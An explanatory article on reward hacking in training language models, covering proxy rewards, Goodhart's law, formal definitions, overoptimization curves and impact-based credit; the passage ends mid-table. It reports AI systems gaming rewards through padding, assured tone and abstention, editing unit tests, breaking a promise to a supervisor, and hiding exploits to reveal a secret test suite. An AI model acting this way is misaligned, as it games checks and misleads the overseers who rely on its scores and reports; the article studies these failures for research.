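# How agents game proxy rewards through verbosity, confidence and abstention

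## Rewards, proxies and Goodhart's law

Developers often train AI systems by trial and error. A person or a program scores the system's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more common. The score should track a quality the developers care about, such as whether an answer is correct and useful, but it usually does so only in part. A system can then raise its score by writing more, sounding more certain, or declining questions it might get wrong, without helping the reader. A measure becomes less reliable once someone, or some training process, works to raise it. This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, and economists and social scientists described it in human institutions decades before language models existed.

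### Training by reward

This kind of trial and error is called reinforcement learning. The *agent* is whatever acts, here usually a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do, which for a language model means assigning a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. The *reward* is the score for what the agent did. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that can turn a heater on or off. It earns one point when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, but over many attempts it settles on a sensible policy.

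Language models fit this scheme with a few changes. The agent starts as a model already trained on a large amount of text and, usually, on examples of good answers, so its first attempts are far from random. A whole reply counts as a single action, and the agent receives one reward, when the reply is complete. In each round of training, the current policy writes several replies to a prompt, each reply receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This repeats over many thousands of prompts. The adjustment does not depend on why a reply scored well, so if long replies happen to score better, the policy drifts towards long replies, whether or not their length caused the higher scores.

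### Where the score comes from

People could in principle score every reply, but training consumes far more replies than people can read. The standard answer is a *reward model*, a second model that learns from a limited stock of human judgements and then scores new replies in the raters' place. Raters typically see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a number r, and its training fits these numbers to the raters' choices on an assumption that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

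P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of one point therefore means that raters would choose the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time, and a gap of two points about 88%. Training can use a modest number of prompts. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT largely followed, Lambert gives about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

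Developers can also use another language model as a judge in place of the rater. If a task has a checkable result, they don't need a judge. *CLIPO* (2026), a paper on training with automatic checks, gives two typical examples: unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare its behaviour with what the programmer specified, and equivalence checkers, which compare a final mathematical answer with the known one. The reward is then usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Rewards can also come from user behaviour. Users give indirect feedback when they ask for a fresh reply, close the tab or write an angry message, and Lambert discusses such signals as a possible supplement to paid raters. Impact scores are meant to measure what difference an agent's output made afterwards.

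### The KL penalty

An agent that chases a score without restraint can end up a long way from the competent model it started as. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters. The usual restraint is the *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the policy away from its starting point. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

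where the reference model is normally a frozen copy of the agent from before this stage of training, and β sets the price of movement. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, one takes outputs that the current policy produces, asks for each how much more probable it is under the policy than under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero when the two models behave identically.

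The KL penalty is large when training promotes outputs that the reference model would hardly ever have written, and small when it promotes outputs the model already wrote fairly often. Suppose, for illustration, that the reference model gives a long reply to a prompt one time in five, and training raises that to four times in five while changing nothing else. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln ¼, or about 0.83, so at β = 0.1 the penalty reduces the reward by 0.08 points. If training instead raised a string of gibberish from one in a million to four in five, the penalty would be about 1.06 points, nearly thirteen times as much. The KL penalty is therefore a fair defence against nonsense, but a much weaker one against long-windedness, an assured tone or a polite refusal, all of which an ordinary language model already produces. It also doesn't separate good changes from bad ones, since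 it measures only distance from the reference model.

Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular restraint in training from human feedback as of 2026, but some training runs omit it. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains on mathematics with correctness as the only reward, leaves it out to encourage exploration. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as also omitting it.

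### Group normalisation

A raw score says little until one knows what to expect. Seven out of ten is a good mark on a hard question and a poor one on an easy question. Older methods trained an additional network, often about as large as the agent, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which has since become very common. The agent writes a group of replies to the same prompt (64 of them in DeepSeek's own training run), and the algorithm compares each reply with the rest of its group:

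A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

This step is called *group normalisation*, and its result, A_i, is the advantage. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect. In the basic version, every token in a reply receives the same advantage. If a reply with one sentence of correct answer and six of padding scores above its group's average, training makes the padding more likely along with the answer.

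If four replies earn rewards of 8, 6, 6 and 4, their mean reward is 6. The deviations from the mean are 2, 0, 0 and −2. Their squares average 2, so the standard deviation is √2, about 1.41. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

Suppose instead that the rewards are 6.1, 6.0, 6.0 and 5.9. The mean is again 6, the standard deviation is about 0.071, and the advantages are again +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a large gap in the score and a trivial one. If four replies are equally good, but one earns an extra tenth of a point because the scorer slightly favours bullet points, training pushes towards bullet points about as hard as it would towards a real improvement. One remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement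 Learning from Human Feedback* uses a variant that does this, called Dr. GRPO. Without the division, the four advantages would be 2, 0, 0 and −2 in the first case and 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1 in the second.

When all the replies in a group earn the same reward, there is nothing to learn from comparing them. *KARL* (2026), a paper on reducing false statements by language models, adds a small constant to the standard deviation, which prevents division by zero in this case. *Reasoning Curriculum* drops these groups and keeps only those with at least one correct and one incorrect reply.

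### Why the score is nearly always a proxy

For Lambert's thermostat, the score and the goal are almost the same: the owner wants the room near 70°F, and the reward is a temperature reading. A few tasks for language models come close to this, such as proving a fixed mathematical statement in a form that a computer can verify line by line, but most do not. Users want answers that are true, relevant, clear, suitably brief and open about uncertainty, and the balance among these depends on who is asking and why. How well an answer meets these wants is its *true quality*. Nothing measures this directly, so training uses a substitute score, called a *proxy reward*.

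Each source of scores has its own flaws. Paid raters work under controlled conditions, with limited time and often without the knowledge to check a claim, and their preferences may differ from those of the system's users. A reward model adds its own errors to theirs and has to reduce many considerations to one number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this reduction as the root problem, because once very different replies can earn the same score, training does not favour the better one. An AI judge's scores reflect the blind spots of the underlying model. Automatic checkers are objective about what they check, but they check little. Wang and colleagues point out that a test of the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented working the same mark as a sound derivation. User behaviour is ambiguous, since a person who closes the tab may have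 found the answer or given up.

An imperfect proxy is generally useful at the start of training, because the untrained policy's higher-scoring replies tend to be better. But training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, which leads to kinds of reply that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores rest on the least evidence. Lambert describes the typical pattern as two curves, with the proxy reward climbing steadily while true quality rises for a time, levels off and then falls.

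Over-optimising a proxy is different from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An agent that has over-optimised a proxy may still score well on new examples if they are scored with the same proxy. New test questions will therefore not reveal the problem unless someone also measures quality in another way.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England in the 1970s. Goodhart (1997) describes its origin in *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career. His statistical work for the Bank had found a stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used that finding as one argument for lifting its direct controls on credit in 1971. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, which includes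 interest-bearing deposits, though it held for narrow money. Goodhart blamed much of the failure on the banks, which were now free to compete. They offered such attractive rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Other countries had similar trouble, and the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen to watch.

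Goodhart turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. Lambert quotes it as "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." In the memoir, Goodhart puts it more bluntly, writing that the regularity "will collapse" when a government relies on it.

The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came two decades later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her essay *'Improving ratings'* (1997) concerns the spread of audits in British universities. The sentence refers to examination performance, according to the entry *Goodhart's Law* in FORRT's glossary for researchers.

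The American psychologist Donald Campbell had meanwhile reached a similar conclusion about public programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, teaching contractors in Texarkana who were paid for gains in pupils' test scores taught the pupils the answers to particular test items. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell arguably formulated the idea first, and that each law began as a statement about a particular field.

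The three formulations make different claims, though people tend to treat them as one. Goodhart's sentence is about one quantity losing its power to predict another. For a language model, the two quantities might be the length of a reply and its quality. Length may predict quality well among replies that nobody has trained for length, and stop predicting it once training selects for length. Strathern's sentence leaves out the second quantity and the hedge. It is easier to remember, but taken literally it is too strong for trained agents, because quality often does improve for a while under a proxy. Campbell's law is a matter of degree, which fits those two curves better, and it adds a second kind of damage. In Texarkana, the scores stopped showing what pupils knew, and the teaching also got worse.

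All three also had people in mind, who know the target and change their behaviour to meet it. A policy can learn to game its reward without representing the score or intending to exploit it, because training reinforces whatever scored well. *Gaming* here refers to a result of selection and does not imply blame.

### An invented example

Suppose a hypothetical AI judge scores an assistant's replies to factual questions, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Every reply starts with 5 points. A correct answer adds 2 points and a wrong one subtracts 3. Each hundred words beyond the first hundred adds 1 point, and a confident tone adds 1. A reply that gives no answer loses no points and can still earn them for length and tone. Users, however, want the correct answer in few words, with a warning where it is uncertain.

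Length pays directly. A correct answer in 100 plain words scores 7, and the same answer spread over 300 words scores 9.

An answer scores higher if it sounds confident, whether or not it is right. A wrong 100-word answer scores 2 if it admits doubt and 3 if it does not.

On hard questions, the judge gives non-answers higher scores than attempts. If the assistant has a probability p of being correct, a short, plain attempt has an expected score of 5 + 2p − 3(1 − p) = 2 + 5p. A short non-answer always scores 5, so it does better whenever p is below 0.6. On a question where the assistant would be right half the time, an attempt scores 4.5 on average, less than a non-answer, even though a user who could easily check the answer would prefer the attempt.

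Now let the assistant write four replies to one question, and apply group normalisation to the judge's marks:

| Reply | Words | Tone | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | plain | 7 | −0.17 |
| Correct | 300 | plain | 9 | +1.18 |
| Wrong | 300 | assured | 5 | −1.52 |
| No answer | 300 | assured | 8 | +0.51 |

The judge penalises the error and gives the wrong reply the lowest score. But the short correct reply, which the users would like best, scores just below the group's mean of 7.25, so the update makes it less likely. The long non-answer scores above the mean and becomes more likely.

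## When a rising score counts as gaming

The invented judge rewarded length and tone by an explicit rule, so its mistakes are easy to find. A learned reward model has no written rule. When its scores rise, the replies may be better, more padded, or both. Telling these apart requires a definition of gaming, which most researchers call *reward hacking*. Two formal definitions have appeared since 2022, and they classify some ordinary cases differently.

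### Two definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions across a set of policies. Write J_proxy(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π, and J_true(π) for its average true quality. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

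In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers true quality. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Suppose an assistant can answer a certain question in three ways, again with invented numbers:

| Reply | Share under the starting policy | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 25% | 3 | 2 |
| Full | 70% | 8 | 7 |
| Padded | 5% | 5 | 9 |

Switching from always writing full replies to always writing padded ones raises the proxy score from 7 to 9 but lowers quality from 8 to 5, so the pair of proxy and quality is hackable.

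A proxy that ranks the three replies correctly can still reward a drop in quality. Suppose it gives 2 points to a brief reply, 3 to a padded one and 10 to a full one. An agent that always pads scores 3, with a quality of 5. An agent that writes a full reply a quarter of the time and a brief one otherwise scores 4 on average, but its average quality is only 4.25. A language model's policy is a set of probabilities, so such mixtures are always possible, and the spacing of the scores matters as well as their order. In true quality, the padded reply lies 40% of the way from brief to full, so to prevent this the proxy would have to place it at exactly 40% too.

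Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including those that randomize their actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant, and so gives no training signal, or if it ranks every policy exactly as true quality does. The result still holds when only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered. For a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. In one of the paper's examples, a robot cleans a house whose owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2. A proxy that gives 1 point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives 2 points for the attic and bedroom together but only 1 for the kitchen alone, which the owner would prefer.

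Practically every proxy for a language model is therefore hackable, and knowing this does little to help predict whether a given training run will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts behaviours with high quality and low proxy reward that would never arise in training, such as an agent solving climate change while learning to wash dishes.

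Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must correlate positively with true reward under the reference policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets lower true reward than the reference policy. The correlation condition excludes rewards that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the negative of true quality, which would certainly lower quality if used for training.

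Under the table's starting policy, which serves as the reference, average quality is 6.6 and the correlation between proxy and quality is high, at 0.88. The policy with the highest proxy reward always pads, and its quality is lower, at 5. Both conditions hold, so this is also hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

If a padded reply had a quality of 7 instead of 5, the starting policy would average 6.7 and an agent that always pads would average 7. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would not count this as hacking, because the agent does better than the starting policy. The proxy and true rewards are still a hackable pair in Skalse and colleagues' sense, and users still get padding when they could have had a full reply worth 8. Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold also depends on how good the starting model was, so a poor one makes almost any trained policy look acceptable.

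The definition does pick out clear failures. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it in five simulated settings, and in all of them the proxy correlated with true reward until training broke the correlation. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. The trained cars blocked a motorway on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. True reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. In a language-model test, where a large reward model stood in for true quality and a smaller one served as the proxy, true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2. The paper also derives a penalty for straying from the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has since adopted the definition, describing it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

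### Why the correlation breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant sorted the causes into four variants of Goodhart's law in 2018, before either definition existed. Reply length can illustrate most of these variants.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals quality plus random error, the highest scores go partly to good replies and partly to lucky ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect for normally distributed quality and error, which with both averages set to zero is

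expected quality = proxy score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, a reply that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Manheim and Garrabrant call this gap unavoidable, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it is the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can discount the score for noise. Under this formula, expected quality still rises with the score, though more slowly, so this noise can explain disappointing gains but not a decline in quality.

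*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) later found that the effect depends on how errors are distributed. It is very weak when errors are normally distributed. But if very large errors are common enough, with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A reward model that makes rare but very large errors may therefore be more dangerous than one that often makes small ones.

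*Extremal* Goodhart appears when selection moves outside the range in which the relation between proxy and goal held. For example, longer answers may always be better in a reward model's training data. The reward model then learns to reward length without limit, and the policy writes answers longer than any the raters saw.

In the *causal* variant, the proxy and the goal share a cause, and training changes the proxy directly. For example, length predicts quality because informative answers tend to be long, but adding words to an answer does not add information. Rewarding length can therefore fail even when answers are of ordinary length.

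*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Like the breeders, a trained policy responds to an incentive, though it may not have started with a competing goal.

The variants often occur together, and one padded reply can be an instance of several, but they need different checks. Adding very long, bad answers to the reward model's training data would address the extremal problem. A developer could expose the causal problem by scoring the same content at two lengths.

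### The curves and their geometry

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation can go before quality declines. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the "gold" standard of quality. Its judgements trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured distance from the starting model as d = √KL, the square root of the divergence that the KL penalty charges for. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed two formulas:

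Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the size of the gain and β the rate at which it erodes, with separate values for each method. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak for best-of-n at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 replies.

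The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Proxy scores kept climbing, eventually roughly in proportion to d, but no formula described them well. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so quality held up for longer. A KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, although this result may depend on the training settings. Gao and colleagues interpreted the shortfall in α as mainly regressional and the decline due to β as mainly extremal. Because the gold standard was itself a model, the curves cannot show the gap between what raters choose and what people want.

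A year later, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offered a geometric explanation of the rise and fall. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A reward function is a direction, and a policy's average reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Probabilities cannot fall below zero, so the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. For an assistant with three kinds of reply, the shape is a triangle with always-brief, always-full and always-padded at its corners.

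Training that follows the steepest path for the proxy moves in a straight line until it hits a side, and then slides along it. The path for the original table, with the padded reply's quality at 5, looks like this:

| Stage | Brief | Full | Padded | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 70% | 5% | 5.85 | 6.60 |
| No brief replies left | 0% | 76% | 24% | 7.48 | 7.29 |
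| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 9.00 | 5.00 |

At first the policy stops giving brief replies, which score low on both proxy and quality, so quality improves. After that, it can raise the proxy only by replacing full replies with padded ones. The reward and the agent's knowledge are the same as before, but no remaining change improves both proxy and quality. The angle between the two rewards here is about 53 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues show that any angle below 90 degrees guarantees an initial gain if training starts inside the shape, and that a smaller angle makes a later fall less likely.

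Their experiments also measured how often true reward rises and then falls, which the hackability theorem leaves open. This happened in 19.3% of 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments and rewards. The rate reflects how the researchers sampled rewards and would not carry over to language models, but it shows that a hackable proxy often causes no decline. They also devised a rule for stopping early, given an upper limit on the angle. It prevented every fall but reduced the reward by an average of between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment.

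### Does finite evaluation make gaming inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no choice of training method or evaluator can remove the problem. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers with several tasks shift effort towards those an employer can measure. The argument has four premises:

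1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
3. The agent's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent's resources are finite.

The proof also assumes that the agent acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the dimensions, with diminishing returns to effort on each. Let w be the designer's weight on a dimension, r the evaluator's weight, and s the share of behaviour that the evaluation drives, between 0 and 1. An evaluated dimension then has an effective weight of s·r + (1 − s)·w, and an unevaluated one has (1 − s)·w. Unevaluated dimensions always lose weight relative to evaluated ones, so they receive less effort than the designer would choose, and total quality falls short of the best achievable.

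Suppose two dimensions both have w = 1 but only one is evaluated, with r = 1 and s = 0.5. The effective weights are then 1 for the evaluated dimension and 0.5 for the other. If the quality of each dimension is the square root of the effort devoted to it, the ideal split of 10 units of effort is 5 and 5, for a total quality of 4.47. The agent instead puts 8 units into the evaluated dimension and 2 into the other, for a total of 4.24.

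That is about 5% below the ideal, but not necessarily below the starting model, which might have split its effort 9 and 1 and achieved 4.0. The theorem therefore establishes a shortfall from the ideal, which is a weaker result than the decline in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition or the "reward hacking" in the paper's title.

Few would dispute Wang and Huang's premise that quality has several dimensions, except for narrow tasks such as proving a fixed statement. Their premise that a single overall score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated the model behind it, is weaker. A single score can give the right incentives for every dimension if it weights them correctly, since the designer's own objective in their proof is such a weighted sum. A reward model that reads the whole reply can respond to most of its qualities, and its usual fault is weighting them wrongly. Wrong weights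 also distort effort in Wang and Huang's model, so much of their conclusion survives, but the cause is then how closely a proxy must match the goal, a problem Skalse and colleagues had already identified.

We can safely assume the basic form of the third premise, that behaviour responds to the score, because training would be pointless otherwise. But the proof also assumes that the agent has finished adjusting. Developers can stop training before then, and the curves above suggest that they often should.

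Finite resources matter only where quality dimensions compete for them. Careful reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence, and Wang and Huang accept that such overlap reduces the distortion. Verbosity is a particularly poor example of this competition, since a concise answer usually takes fewer tokens than a padded one.

A fifth premise extends the argument to agents that use tools. Under this premise, each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each of some fixed share of the pairs of tools. If every pair counts, 10 tools add at least 55 dimensions and 20 tools at least 210. Evaluation budgets rarely grow that fast, so the share of dimensions they cover shrinks towards zero as the number of tools grows. But the number of dimensions does not measure harm, and a single check of the final result may catch errors from many pairs.

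### Similar failures with other causes

Other problems, such as *overfitting*, can also occur while a score rises. Unlike gaming, overfitting shows up when the same scorer is used on new prompts. Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. Developers still need to separate it from gaming, because adding prompts can fix overfitting but won't stop a scorer from rewarding padding.

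Training can also destroy an ability. A model that answers poorly in Welsh after training on English may have lost the skill without the loss raising its reward. If a plain instruction, such as a request for a two-sentence answer, restores the good behaviour, the model still has the ability and gaming becomes the more likely explanation.

*Tampering* means interfering with the process that produces the score, for instance by editing the unit tests that an agent's code has to pass. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking, but note that the boundary is imprecise because a reward function could in principle penalise the interference too. Tampering calls for a different remedy, since a better reward model won't help if the agent can overwrite the model's scores. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will move from gaming an evaluation to degrading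 it.

An *acceptable trade-off* is a loss on one dimension that the designers would knowingly accept for a gain on another. For example, a medical answer may need an extra hundred words to mention a dangerous drug interaction. The answer is longer but better overall, so its score should rise. This judgement depends on what the designers count as quality, which they need to decide before they see the results. Otherwise, they can excuse any side effect as a trade-off.

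### Whether the model must know about its grader

The assistant in the triangle example doesn't need to know that a judge exists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts to what it believes the grader rewards. A model that does neither might still learn a narrow habit that earns reward, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped.

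To measure reward-seeking, researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how any model behaved. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed to complete a coding task.

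The test used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The model became more sensitive to what the grader rewarded as training went on, at least in this run and on fairly short tasks.

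Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained until they cheated by editing test files. This time the documents were about coding style, and the researchers measured how far each model's style shifted towards the grader's supposed preference. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version, compared with 2 and 15 for Kimi K2.5. Both models had learned to cheat, but Kimi K2.5 was far less sensitive to beliefs about the grader. The comparison is imperfect because the documents concerned OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company. Still, the result fits the view that a model can game its reward without knowing about its grader, and that training on gameable tasks can produce a model that does know about it.

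Such knowledge does change the risk, because a habit of padding shows up wherever the model writes, while a reward-seeker may behave well in any test it takes to be graded. In 2022, Gao and colleagues left adversarial Goodhart out of their account because their models were too weak for it. By 2026, Højmark and colleagues could cite an evaluation by the testing organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a secret test suite.

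### A practical test

A developer who suspects gaming can check whether the score rose, whether independently measured quality stayed flat or fell, and whether the behaviour changes to match when someone changes the scoring.

The score should have risen on prompts that the training did not use, which rules out overfitting to the training prompts. The measure of quality must not share the proxy's faults. A second reward model trained on the same raters' choices would probably share their preference for length, so blind expert grading or fact-checking is better. The developer should also measure quality at several checkpoints, because comparing only the start and end of training can miss padding that began partway through. In the version of the example where a padded reply has a quality of 7, quality rises from 6.7 at the start to 7.8 when the brief replies run out, then falls to 7.0 at the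 end. Comparing only the first and last figures would show an improvement and miss the later decline.

For the last check, the developer removes the reward suspected of causing the behavior, or turns it into a penalty, and trains again from the same starting model. If the proxy gave a padded reply 6 points instead of 9, the full reply would score highest, and training would lead to full replies. If the padding persisted, something else would be causing it, perhaps the starting model's habits or the training algorithm. Højmark and colleagues' experiment instead changed a model's beliefs about the score. That would have no effect on a policy that doesn't represent a grader, but retraining on a changed score would still change the policy's behavior.

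If a second training run is too expensive, best-of-n sampling can approximate it. Researchers draw many replies from the starting model, select the highest-scoring one under each version of the score, and check whether the padding disappears. Gao and colleagues found that the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. However, a behaviour that the starting model almost never shows would not turn up in the sample.

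## Scores for an agent's impact

The rewards described so far score an agent's output directly. Developers can instead try to reward the output's effects, such as a programmer keeping the code or a team of agents reaching a better answer because one of them took part. Padding that changes nothing should then earn no reward. But impact is the difference between the outcome with the agent's output and the outcome without it, and only one of these happens. Developers have to estimate the missing outcome, the *counterfactual*, or choose a score that ignores it. Both approaches produce a *proxy impact score*, a proxy reward meant to capture the difference an agent made.

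Suppose agents A, B and C together write an answer that scores 0.65 for quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Without C, the answer would score 0.60, so C's *marginal contribution* is 0.05. A judge model that reads the transcript credits C with a third of the result, about 0.22, because C wrote the most. If training uses the judge's figure, C can increase its reward by writing more, even if the answer doesn't improve.

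Even the first figure depends on what "without C" means. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) allow an absent agent to be replaced with either no output or the output of a frozen reference model. An agent that does routine work has a large impact compared with no output, but almost none compared with a competent reference model.

### What users keep and what researchers cite

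The easiest impact score to collect is user acceptance, which counts suggestions the user accepts or edits that are still in the file a week later. This score doesn't account for what the user would have done alone, so completing a line that a programmer was about to type scores as high as fixing a bug that would have taken a day to find. Some edits survive only because nobody checked them. Advice that a user reads, learns from and then rewrites scores nothing, and neither does a warning that stops a bad change. If the score is the share of suggestions kept, an agent can also raise it by making only safe suggestions. The section on abstention discusses this problem in Cursor's coding agents.

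Researchers have also trained agents to propose scientific ideas that will be cited. Citations take years to accumulate, so the agents are rewarded for predicted citations. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a judge to pick the more cited paper in each of 720,341 pairs, matched by field and period. The larger version of the judge was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training, and did about as well on papers published after its training period. A second model proposed several follow-up ideas to a paper. The judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

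The judge learned from the abstracts of finished papers, though. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) object that this makes it sensitive to surface cues, such as the wording of results. They removed results from their descriptions of ideas and paired each idea with the research goal it served. Their reward model sorts ideas into five levels of citations per year. It picked the right level 48.0% of the time and came within one level 90.6% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the share of generated ideas rated as impactful rose from 30.66% to 51.66%. Models made those ratings by comparing the new ideas with published ones, so the ratings don't show that anyone would cite the new ideas.

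Even a perfect forecast of citations would measure uptake rather than impact. A much-cited idea may be one that another group would have published a month later, and a negative result that saves others a year of work may attract few citations. Developers can at least make the forecast harder to game. *TIGER* (2026) trains idea generators on the tastes of individual researchers. Before scoring, a frozen model rewrites each idea in neutral words so that persuasive wording alone does not raise the reward.

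Votes and engagement arrive much faster than citations, but they also measure how people react. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) links competition for audiences to misalignment in language models.

### Credit from a judge

Within a team of agents, a judge can divide the credit by reading the transcript. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a credibility score, which determines how much its answers count. After each question, a judge model rates the team's answer with a number r between −1 and 1 and estimates each agent's contribution c. Each score then changes as follows, where η sets the speed of learning:

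new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × c × r)

In the main experiments, three of the five agents had instructions to insert subtle errors. With one set of agents, the credibility scores raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 65% to 75.5%. But on the same kind of problem, a simple majority vote did better than the scores, even though the saboteurs were in the majority. This was partly because some saboteurs switched to the correct answer during the discussion. The method also depends heavily on the judge. When a small Llama model replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, accuracy fell by 54%.

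A judge rewards contributions that are visible in the transcript. It may miss a one-line remark that sent the team in the right direction, and it can mistake restatement for a contribution. Ebrahimi and colleagues hide the contribution scores from the agents "to prevent strategic gaming", which is reasonable in their system, where the scores only weight the answers. Secrecy would help much less if developers trained agents on these scores, since training can produce a policy that games a reward even if the reward is never shown to it.

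### Marginal and Shapley credit

Removing one agent at a time gives a direct estimate of each agent's marginal contribution, but these estimates rarely add up to the team's score. To see why, suppose that the team in the example would have achieved the following scores with other members:

| Members | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A alone, or B alone | 0.40 |
| C alone | 0.30 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.50 |
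| A and B | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.65 |

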